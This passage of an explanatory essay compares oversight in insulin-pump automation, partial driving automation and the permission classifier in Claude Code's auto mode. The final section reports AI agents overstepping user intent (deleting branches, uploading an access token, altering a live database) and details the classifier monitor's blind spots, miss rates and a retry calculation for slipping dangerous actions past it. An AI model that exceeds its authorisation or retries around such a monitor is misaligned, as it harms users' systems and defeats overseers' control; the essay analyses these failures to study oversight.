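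The proposal gives equal weight to patients' reports of distress and quality of life. This is sensible because some people in FCL@Home felt that full automation reduced their control and flexibility, even though they no longer had to give a bolus for meals.

### Alarms, failed sensors and recalls

Automated dosing depends on sensor readings. In the 2019 trial, the system was in automatic mode for a median of 90% of the time, which leaves 2.4 hours a day without it. Without readings, Control-IQ returns to the background rate the patient has programmed, and the patient handles corrections. The iLet continues with a background rate calculated from earlier readings and gives corrections only if the patient enters a finger-prick result. Both fallbacks are safer than stopping insulin, but if readings stop during or just after a meal, the algorithm has no sensor data when glucose is changing fastest.

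Early devices returned control to patients too often, adding to the work they were supposed to reduce. The MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid on the American market, needed regular finger-prick calibrations and could leave automatic mode after a long spell of high glucose. Each exit brought alarms and tasks for the patient. Clinicians at Stanford followed 79 people who started using it, and about a third gave up automatic mode within a year, mostly because of sensor problems. Young people at a Colorado clinic who gave up complained of calibrations, alarms and the time the system took.

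Later systems need fewer calibrations, but people still stop using them. In the 2022 trial, 19 of the 219 people with the iLet (9%) stopped using it before the 13 weeks ended.

The tubing is another weak point. If it kinks or comes out, glucose rises and the algorithm increases the dose, but the insulin never reaches the body. Russell and colleagues recorded 214 episodes of high glucose in the iLet group, nearly all of which they attributed to failed infusion sets, and only two in the usual-care group. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the protocol required reports of such failures only from iLet users. These failures are still dangerous, because a pump patient has no long-acting insulin in reserve. In an extension of the trial, a child developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a collection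 of conference summaries.

Software can also fail. In March 2019, Brown and colleagues suspended Control-IQ after finding an error that could stop insulin for several hours or give an unwanted bolus when delivery restarted. Nobody suffered serious harm. For up to four weeks, 33 participants went back to dosing themselves while the sensor only provided readings, until they received an update at home.

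In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. This drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down early, stopping insulin delivery even though the dosing algorithm was not at fault. The Food and Drug Administration counted 224 injuries and no deaths.

### Doses the patient no longer calculates

Patients get less practice at managing their own dosing when a system takes over more of the work. The 33 people who lost Control-IQ in 2019 could manage without it because they had programmed their own background rates and were still counting carbohydrates. An iLet user whose device breaks may not have done either for years.

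How much skill people lose is unknown. The trials lasted six months at most, and those of Control-IQ and the iLet recruited only people who had already used insulin for at least a year. They provide no evidence about people who have relied on automation for a decade, or about children who start using it soon after diagnosis and never learn to calculate a dose.

Some of these skills matter more than others. Patients often misjudge carbohydrates or forget to enter them, and the iLet trial suggests that precise counting isn't essential for good results, so losing that skill may do little harm on a normal day. Patients rarely need to recognise a failed infusion set or know how much insulin to inject without a pump, but when they do, these skills can prevent ketoacidosis. Patients often have hours to respond, which is enough time to follow written instructions, whereas a driver may have to take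 over from a car within seconds.

Patient training has only partly adapted to automation. Isaacs expects clinicians to keep teaching patients to recognise infusion failures even with full automation. MyDiabetes' *Type 1 Diabetes & Technology*, an online course opened on 3 December 2026, still covers carbohydrate ratios, corrections and an "off-pump plan". The device could also help by providing dosing guidance. According to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, when participants returned to their usual treatment after the main iLet trial, some based their doses on the device's guidance, while others resumed their previous doses. Up-to-date guidance would be especially useful to a growing child, whose old doses soon become wrong.

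### Patients who build the algorithm

Some patients understand their system better than most doctors do because they assembled it themselves. People with diabetes and their relatives built the first open-source systems years before companies sold comparable ones. They connected existing pumps and sensors to small computers, and later to phones. Anyone can read the algorithms in these open-source systems, while many commercial algorithms are trade secrets.

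*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes how users changed the design. Early versions relied on users announcing meals, as commercial hybrids did. Users wanted better control after eating, so developers added frequent small boluses and a faster response to unexpected rises in glucose. Some users then adjusted their settings until they could stop announcing meals altogether. They can also choose which meals to announce, such as a large dinner but not a snack, which may keep their skills in use.

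The results are encouraging. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* found that time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months, while time below 54 mg/dL fell slightly. The study had no comparison group, and people who build their own medical device are probably more motivated and technically skilled than the average patient. The trial by Wilkinson and colleagues is better evidence because it randomly assigned participants, but it tested only whether they could stop announcing meals. American regulators have since cleared Tidepool Loop, which uses an algorithm from the same community.

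Adjusting the algorithm's settings lets the patient influence every later dose, whereas the carbohydrate count entered for a meal affects only one. A wrong sensitivity setting therefore keeps affecting doses until someone notices. In the formula above, entering a sensitivity of 20 instead of 40 doubles the correction for the same gap between expected and target glucose. Lal and colleagues, one of whom works with OpenAPS, acknowledge that the OpenAPS algorithm has more settings than any other and that few specialists know how to optimise them.

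Developers have therefore set some limits that users cannot change through ordinary settings. AAPS caps active insulin at 3 units for a child, 7 for a teenager, 12 for an adult and 25 for an insulin-resistant adult. But users choose the category themselves, so an adult who wrongly picks the insulin-resistant category more than doubles the cap. Because the code is open, a determined user could also remove the limit.

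## Driver assistance in which car and driver watch each other

Unlike insulin pump users, who still do part of the dosing, drivers using Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, may do none of the steering or braking for long stretches. They are still responsible for both. These cars need someone in the driver's seat who watches the road and can take over immediately, unlike robotaxis that call on a remote worker. The industry calls this level 2, or partial automation.

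Driver assistance of this kind is a hybrid in which the driver supervises the car and the car checks that the driver is supervising. Carmakers added the check on the driver because people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. The best-known example of this failure is a 2018 crash in Arizona.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car was following a regular route through Tempe. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes, but her phone was streaming a television show. The car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

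The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the pedestrian 350 feet ahead, but never identifies her as one or predicts her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent, but Uber's design leaves emergency braking to the operator |
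| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | She begins to steer left, at 39 mph |

An attentive driver could probably have stopped. At 45 mph a car covers 66 feet per second. If the driver took 2.5 seconds to react, which is slow, the car would travel 165 feet before braking and about 85 feet while braking at 0.8 g. The total is about 250 feet, 100 feet less than the distance available. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

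The operator could respond quickly when prompted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that its self-driving system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. No alert came in time to warn her of the crash, so she had to notice the danger herself.

Uber had removed safeguards that might have helped. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. With the braking on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

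The camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely checked such recordings, so in practice she was not monitored. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the company had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

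### How a car measures attention

Cars monitor drivers in two main ways. A torque sensor detects the slight force of a hand on the steering wheel, but not whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, which comes closer to measuring attention, though a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

BlueCruise has a hands-required mode that uses both sensors and gives its first warning after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel. Its hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped highways and at up to 80 mph, relies on the camera. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the version in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E responds when a driver looks away:

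1. After 5 seconds, a warning appears on the instrument display. A chime sounds too, unless the driver is already looking at the display.
2. A driver who keeps looking at the display gets the chime 3 seconds later.
3. If the driver still doesn't look at the road, the alerts become more urgent, with a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel.
4. Finally, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if it can detect the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops completely if it can't detect the lines.

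The 5-second timer is the weak point because it restarts whenever the camera detects a look at the road, even one of only 0.2 seconds. A driver could spend a whole journey looking away for 4.9 seconds at a time, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, and never get a warning. That driver would be watching the road 4% of the time (0.2 ÷ 5.1). At 120 km/h (75 mph), the car would travel about 160 metres during each look away.

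### Two Ford crashes that the monitors missed

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode ran into a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. Another car had swerved around the Honda moments before. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither its driver nor its software braked. The Honda's driver died.

The Ford recorded where its driver was looking during the last five seconds. He looked mostly at the central screen, probably for directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds, or 8% of the time. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

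Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid false braking, because radar and cameras can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars. The car's emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary car with enough certainty to brake in such conditions.

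Ford had therefore reduced false interventions by accepting more missed hazards and relying on the driver to catch them. This can be reasonable if the driver is watching. But the attention monitor allowed him to look away almost continuously, and the owner's manual did not mention that cruise control would not respond to a stopped car at that speed.

Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using her phone. Ford's camera system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, and Ford had not designed it to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

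The NTSB wants Ford's system to add up a driver's short glances away from the road over a longer period. For example, a car could warn any driver who had watched the road for less than one of the last five seconds. This rule would have caught the San Antonio driver if he had been looking away that much for a little longer than the five seconds on record. It would also produce some false warnings, such as when a driver checks the mirrors before changing lanes. The board also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is engaged, because drivers could switch the braking off and still use hands-free mode.

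Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. But this doesn't answer the board's criticism of the design. The sensors and timers worked as Ford intended, and the car still detected neither the hazard nor the driver's inattention.

Braking for an unresponsive driver is also risky, because it can leave the car stopped in a highway lane, the kind of obstacle the Ford in San Antonio failed to detect.

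### How long people can watch and how fast they can take over

Psychologists measured the vigilance decrement long before cars could steer themselves. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals during long watches. He had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

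A driver may wait weeks for the automation to make a serious mistake. In a four-week trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, drivers whose cars kept themselves centred in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. Only 20 people took part, and some of them had cars without lane centring, but the result is still worrying because the drivers' attention got worse as they became used to the system.

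Drivers also need time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them at intervals to resume control. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds when doing nothing else and 6.1 seconds when reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

At 120 km/h, a car travels 33.3 metres every second. The table adds the 71 metres the car needs to stop when braking at 0.8 g.

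| Time before the driver brakes | Distance travelled in that time | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds (slow reaction by a driver already in control) | 83 m | 154 m |
| 4.6 seconds (median with no other task) | 153 m | 224 m |
| 6.1 seconds (median while reading) | 203 m | 274 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest) | 857 m | 928 m |

These drivers had no emergency and so no reason to hurry. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster when the situation is urgent, and more slowly when they are holding a device or looking away from the road. But drivers can also take over too fast, grabbing the wheel before they have worked out which lane is free.

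All these times start when the car prompts the driver to act. About five and a half minutes or more before the San Antonio crash, the Ford twice prompted its driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. It gave no warning in the five seconds before impact. When a car doesn't detect a hazard, the time budget must also include the wait until the driver happens to look up. If BlueCruise waits its full 5 seconds to warn a distracted driver, who then takes 2.5 seconds to brake, the car needs 7.5 × 33.3 + 71, or about 320 metres, to stop.

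### A controller that asks for help in time

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for building controllers that alert the driver early enough to take over. The method uses synthesis, in which a computer generates a controller from written rules and guarantees that the controller follows them.

Some rules are impossible to guarantee. For example, no controller can promise to keep the car in front in view if a third car may cut in between. Standard synthesis simply reports that no solution exists. Li and colleagues instead generate a controller that drives by itself when it can and hands over to a person when it might fail. They set four requirements:

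- **Monitoring:** the controller decides whether to ask for help from what has already happened, not from predictions.
- **Minimal intervention:** it asks only when necessary, and weighs the risk of failure against the cost of making the person drive.
- **Prescience:** it asks at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T represents the person's response time.
- **Conditional correctness:** it obeys every rule until it asks for help, and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

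The algorithm first works out every way in which other vehicles could force the controller to break a rule. It draws these as a graph in which each point is a traffic situation and each arrow is a move to the next one. It then removes the situations that are too close to failure for a person to respond. Among the remaining arrows, it finds the cheapest set to cut so that no path leads from the start to a failure. The cost of most arrows is

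cost = penalty × steps to the nearest failure ÷ number of moves open to the other vehicles

The designer chooses the penalty for each arrow. An arrow far from any failure has a higher penalty because the person would have to drive for longer. When other vehicles have many possible moves, each move is less likely, so its arrow has a lower penalty.

Each arrow that the algorithm cuts becomes an assumption, such as "the car on the left will not pull in now". The controller is correct as long as the assumptions hold, and a simple monitor checks them during the drive. If the car on the left does pull in, the monitor immediately signals the driver to take over, leaving the driver at least T steps to respond.

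Li and colleagues tried this on a small simulated road where car A has to follow car B without losing sight of it, while car C can get in the way. With T set to one step, the algorithm found three combinations of moves by B and C that should trigger a request. This shows that the method works on a toy problem, which is much simpler than driving on a motorway.

### What the method assumes about the driver

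The guarantee depends on T, which the designer has to supply. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. With half-second steps, 2.5 seconds gives T = 5. The median reader in the simulator would need T = 13, and the slowest driver T = 52. A controller that issued requests 26 seconds ahead would issue many unnecessary ones, because most traffic problems that far off resolve themselves. The guarantee also fails if the car starts out fewer than T steps from a possible failure.

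T can differ from driver to driver, but the method treats it as fixed during a drive. A controller that rarely asks for help gives drivers more time to lose concentration, which probably makes them slower to respond. The requirement to ask as seldom as possible therefore makes it harder to know how early to ask.

The method also assumes that the person takes over when asked and then drives safely. Li and colleagues place no limits on what the person does with the controls, so their guarantee ends at the handover. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) recommends scepticism about assumptions that involve human operators, and argues that a good system should keep trying to meet its goals after an assumption has failed. A car, for example, would keep avoiding obstacles if the driver didn't respond.

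Other researchers have tried to assume less about people or ask less of them. Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, generate advice about what a person must not do and leave every other choice open. If the person ignores the advice, their system looks for a substitute. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) synthesizes a controller that decides when to alert an inattentive driver, but the team had not yet tested the complete system on people.

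*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a controller that learns a model of the driver, gives a hint when the gap to the car in front becomes risky, and brakes if the gap keeps shrinking. Li and colleagues had rejected this kind of override as unsafe because engineers can't fully model a car's surroundings. The 737 MAX crashes support their caution. But a controller that can only prompt the driver for help isn't enough when the driver is asleep or absorbed in a screen.

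The 2014 method suits level 3 automation, a more advanced kind in which drivers may stop watching the road but must take over when asked. Ford plans to launch such an "eyes-free" system in 2028, according to ArcaMax. Asking drivers early enough will matter even more when they are allowed to look away.

### Sleeping drivers and federal investigations

In 2023, Tesla recalled nearly all its cars on American roads, about 2 million, to improve how its older Autopilot system checks that drivers are paying attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked federal officials whether they had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers in sunglasses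 or hats.

Tesla says that Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. The videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, and some may be staged. But if even a few are real, the monitor failed to wake or stop those drivers for at least the length of the video.

NHTSA has two large investigations into FSD. In October 2025 it began to examine 2.9 million Teslas after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026 it escalated another investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in fog and other poor visibility. This investigation could lead to a recall. It concerns the weakness that the Ford crashes exposed, since a driver who relies on warnings is in danger when the car doesn't detect that it needs help.

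NHTSA is also investigating other companies. Its BlueCruise investigation was still open in spring 2026, ArcaMax reported. In September the agency opened one into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

Outsiders often can't tell what part the software played in a crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October on a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the public record was redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found the same problem in federal records. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, not that it caused the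 crash or that the driver had a fair chance to prevent it.

### The driver who overrode the system in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a brick house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that driver assistance was on. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car reached 73 mph (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026).

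Federal investigators at the NTSB supported Tesla's account, reporting in July that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full and overridden the software (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). A driver's statement alone is therefore weak evidence that the software was in control. The driver may have been honest but unaware that the pedal had overridden the system.

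The crash also shows that if the driver has final authority to correct the software's mistakes, the software can't correct the driver's. A car could block full acceleration on a residential street, much as the F-16's system keeps a pilot from flying into the ground. But drivers occasionally need to accelerate hard, for example to get out of the path of a truck. Limiting speed on such streets would be less risky than limiting acceleration, since few emergencies require driving at 73 mph there.

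### Safety figures from Tesla and Ford

Tesla executives have said that FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes two objections from a Reuters investigation. Tesla counted only crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed, but compared them with all American crashes, including minor ones. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features.

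The first mistake alone can produce a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary cars have two crashes per million miles and that airbags deploy in one crash out of five. An equally safe car would have 0.4 airbag crashes over the same distance. Comparing that figure with the ordinary cars' total of two would make the car look five times safer.

Tesla used similar figures in Europe. A manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, but the estimate relied on American data and assumed that Teslas with FSD replaced every vehicle. The Dutch regulator had already approved the system. Sweden's transport agency said it would "look behind headline figures". In the United States, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal have asked NHTSA whether it has evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data.

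Even a fair comparison would measure the car and driver together. When a driver grabs the wheel to prevent a crash, the trip still counts as a safe one with FSD. That is reasonable for judging whether supervised driving is safe, but it can't show that the car would be safe alone. This matters because, according to Condon, Elon Musk plans to turn hundreds of thousands of existing Teslas into fully automatic vehicles.

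Ford announced in December 2026 that its customers had driven a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes killed three people, but this doesn't show that BlueCruise is safer than the American average of about 13 road deaths per billion miles. Its hands-free miles are all on limited-access highways, which are safer than most roads. Three deaths is also only a minimum, because Ford may not know of every crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum.

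The NTSB takes a more negative view. An April story in Claims Journal was headlined "Hands-Free Driving Systems Do Not Improve Safety, NTSB Says." The board's two Ford investigations support the narrower conclusion that the monitoring was too weak to keep those drivers engaged. Two crashes can't show whether hands-free driving makes accidents more or less common.

Better records would help settle the question. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to record what the system and its driver monitor were doing, and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. Researchers could then compare the same models on the same roads with the system on and off, although the comparison could still be biased if drivers use the system when driving is easiest.

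## Permission checks for AI coding agents

Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, asked some programmers to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, and they approved nearly all of them. During 2026 Anthropic handed most of these approvals to a second AI model, which moved Claude Code from human control towards a hybrid.

### From a task to a running command

Claude Code is an *agent*, an AI model that can take actions as well as write text. The user gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and a loop begins:

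1. The model writes a *tool call*, a request to use a particular tool in a particular way. It might request the contents of a file or a command to run on the user's computer.
2. The software around the model decides whether the call may go ahead.
3. If so, the software carries out the call and returns the result to the model.
4. The model uses the result to write its next tool call, and continues until it has finished the task.

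At the second step, a *permission prompt* shows the command and waits for the user to accept or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, which required approval for every file edit and every command. This was strict human control, with a human in the loop, and the agent had to wait if the user was away.

Some actions do need a check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work in a project's shared history. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agents were working on the user's task but went further than the user intended.

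### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' settings are better evidence of whether they are reviewing commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Fighter pilots did much the same with ground warnings that interrupted them too often.

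### How the second model decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August it became the default for individual subscribers and small teams. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use special settings for health data.

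In auto mode, the software sorts each tool call in a fixed order:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow a type of command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule that would allow almost everything.
2. Most file reading, and most editing inside the project folder, goes ahead. The user can review and undo these edits later.
3. A second model, the classifier, checks nearly everything else before it runs.
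4. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

The classifier has to judge both what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. Suppose a user types "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete a group of them from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If the user had asked to delete those branches by name, the same command could go ahead.

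Anthropic lets the classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations because an agent might justify a bad action persuasively. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, since a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

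### Two stages and two kinds of error

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second check, which reasons before it answers, reviews whatever the first one flags. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

| | Harmless calls blocked (false interventions) | Overeager actions allowed (missed hazards) |
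|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false interventions by a factor of 21 but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate). In 10,000 calls, the full system would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block 40 harmless ones, or about five false interventions for each correct one. That ratio would be intolerable in a car that refused to start for sober drivers, but a blocked agent usually needs only one retry to find another route.

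In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier might correctly identify the force-push but treat the request as permission for it. Unlike the F-16's computer, which has a map of the ground, a classifier can't be given a complete description of what a user wants.

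### When the classifier keeps blocking

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Random errors would almost never cause three false blocks in a row. If each harmless call had an independent 0.4% chance of a block, the probability for any three calls would be

0.004³ ≈ 1 in 16 million

Three blocks in a row almost always have a common cause. The agent may be trying to do something it shouldn't, or the classifier may lack information about the company's systems. The documentation says the second is the usual explanation. A person can often tell which it is. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

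The fallback is weaker when nobody is there to answer. At launch, a fully unattended run ended after repeated blocks. Under the current rules, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work to a misunderstanding, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, an agent that tried five versions of a dangerous action would get at least one past the classifier with a probability of

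1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

The real figure is probably lower, because the five versions would resemble one another and the software instructs the agent not to work around a block. Still, a limit on attempts protects the user when the classifier makes mistakes. The redesigned MCAS has a similar limit and can activate only once.

### A machine that monitors another machine

The three patterns assume that a monitoring machine watches a person or the effects of that person's actions. The classifier in auto mode instead watches another machine on the user's behalf. Munir and colleagues did not cover this case in 2013, when systems rarely contained a second machine that could misinterpret its instructions.

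The classifier most closely resembles run-time assurance for aircraft. Engineers can fully understand the aircraft checker, but the classifier is a large AI model, and it judges commands against a person's wishes rather than physical limits.

Claude Code as a whole still fits the hybrid pattern best. The user sets the task and can interrupt, while the classifier blocks actions on its own.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
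|---|---|---|
| Who acts by default | Nobody, until the user approves | The agent, unless the classifier blocks the action |
| Who watches whom | User watches the agent | Classifier watches the agent; user checks in or reviews the finished work |
| Final authority | User | User, who can permit many blocked actions by naming them, or leave auto mode |
| Fallback | The agent waits | Prompts return after repeated blocks, if a user is present |

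### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with manual approval in a controlled study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

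The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, although these testers were constantly answering prompts rather than waiting for something to happen. Auto mode's rate stayed level regardless of session length.

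Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even before the prompts had piled up. Some may not have understood the commands, while others may have shown automation bias, assuming that a well-known tool would not propose anything harmful. Fewer prompts might therefore raise the share of dangerous commands that people reject from 5% to 17%, but nothing in the study suggests that this change alone would raise it much further.

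### What the person adds

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and auto mode allowed it, the two together would stop

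137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person raises that by 0.6 percentage points. All 1,053 people would have to answer prompts throughout their sessions to catch those six extra cases.

A second reviewer usually adds more when the two make different mistakes. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, both would have missed about

910 × 116 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 100 commands

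They actually missed 110. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands the classifier missed. The most likely explanation is that some commands were harder than others for both the testers and the classifier to recognize as harmful. The Patriot batteries that confirmed one another's reports in 2003 had a similar weakness.

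Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in this study, compared with 17% of the overeager actions in the earlier one. The improvement may not be real. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The studies also tested different things. This one used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, while the earlier one used actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions while trying to help. The 17% is the better estimate of how often auto mode misses overeager actions, though Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Anthropic also had outside firms attack the system, and it strengthened the classifier after one of these tests.

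### People working on their own code

The testers had no stake in the code. A programmer whose own database is about to be deleted has a much stronger reason to read the prompt and may recognise a name that a stranger would not, so real users could do considerably better than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands they faced were clearly dangerous. Real users are often in the middle of other work and may have several agents running at once.

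To match auto mode on these commands, people working on their own code would have to be six or seven times as good as the testers. Familiarity with the code might not make that much difference for an obviously destructive command. It could matter far more for the classifier's typical mistake, since users know whether "clean up the PR" included permission to overwrite the shared history. Neither the classifier nor the paid testers had that information, so the gain of 0.6 points is a poor estimate of what an attentive owner would add.

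Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These sessions involved people's own work, but nobody assigned the users to a mode. If users return to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the approvals help. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so if auto mode sets off more flags over harmless actions, its percentage will fall without any gain in safety. Anthropic designed both comparisons and has a commercial interest in agents that can run for longer. A trial that randomly assigned consenting programmers to manual approval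 or auto mode on their own projects, with harmless planted commands, would answer the question much better.

Such a trial could also test a narrower role for the user, who would review only the calls on which the two stages disagreed. In the earlier tests, the first stage flagged and the second stage then cleared about 8% of harmless calls and about 10% of dangerous actions. Users reviewing these calls would catch one or two more dangerous actions in every 100 if they recognised them as often as the testers did, and about nine more if they recognised nine out of ten. But they would still be prompted on roughly one call in 12, which may be enough to bring back approval fatigue.

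### Plans and high-stakes changes

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes changes for the user to approve before it makes any. Users reject 39% of these proposals, compared with only 3% of permission prompts.

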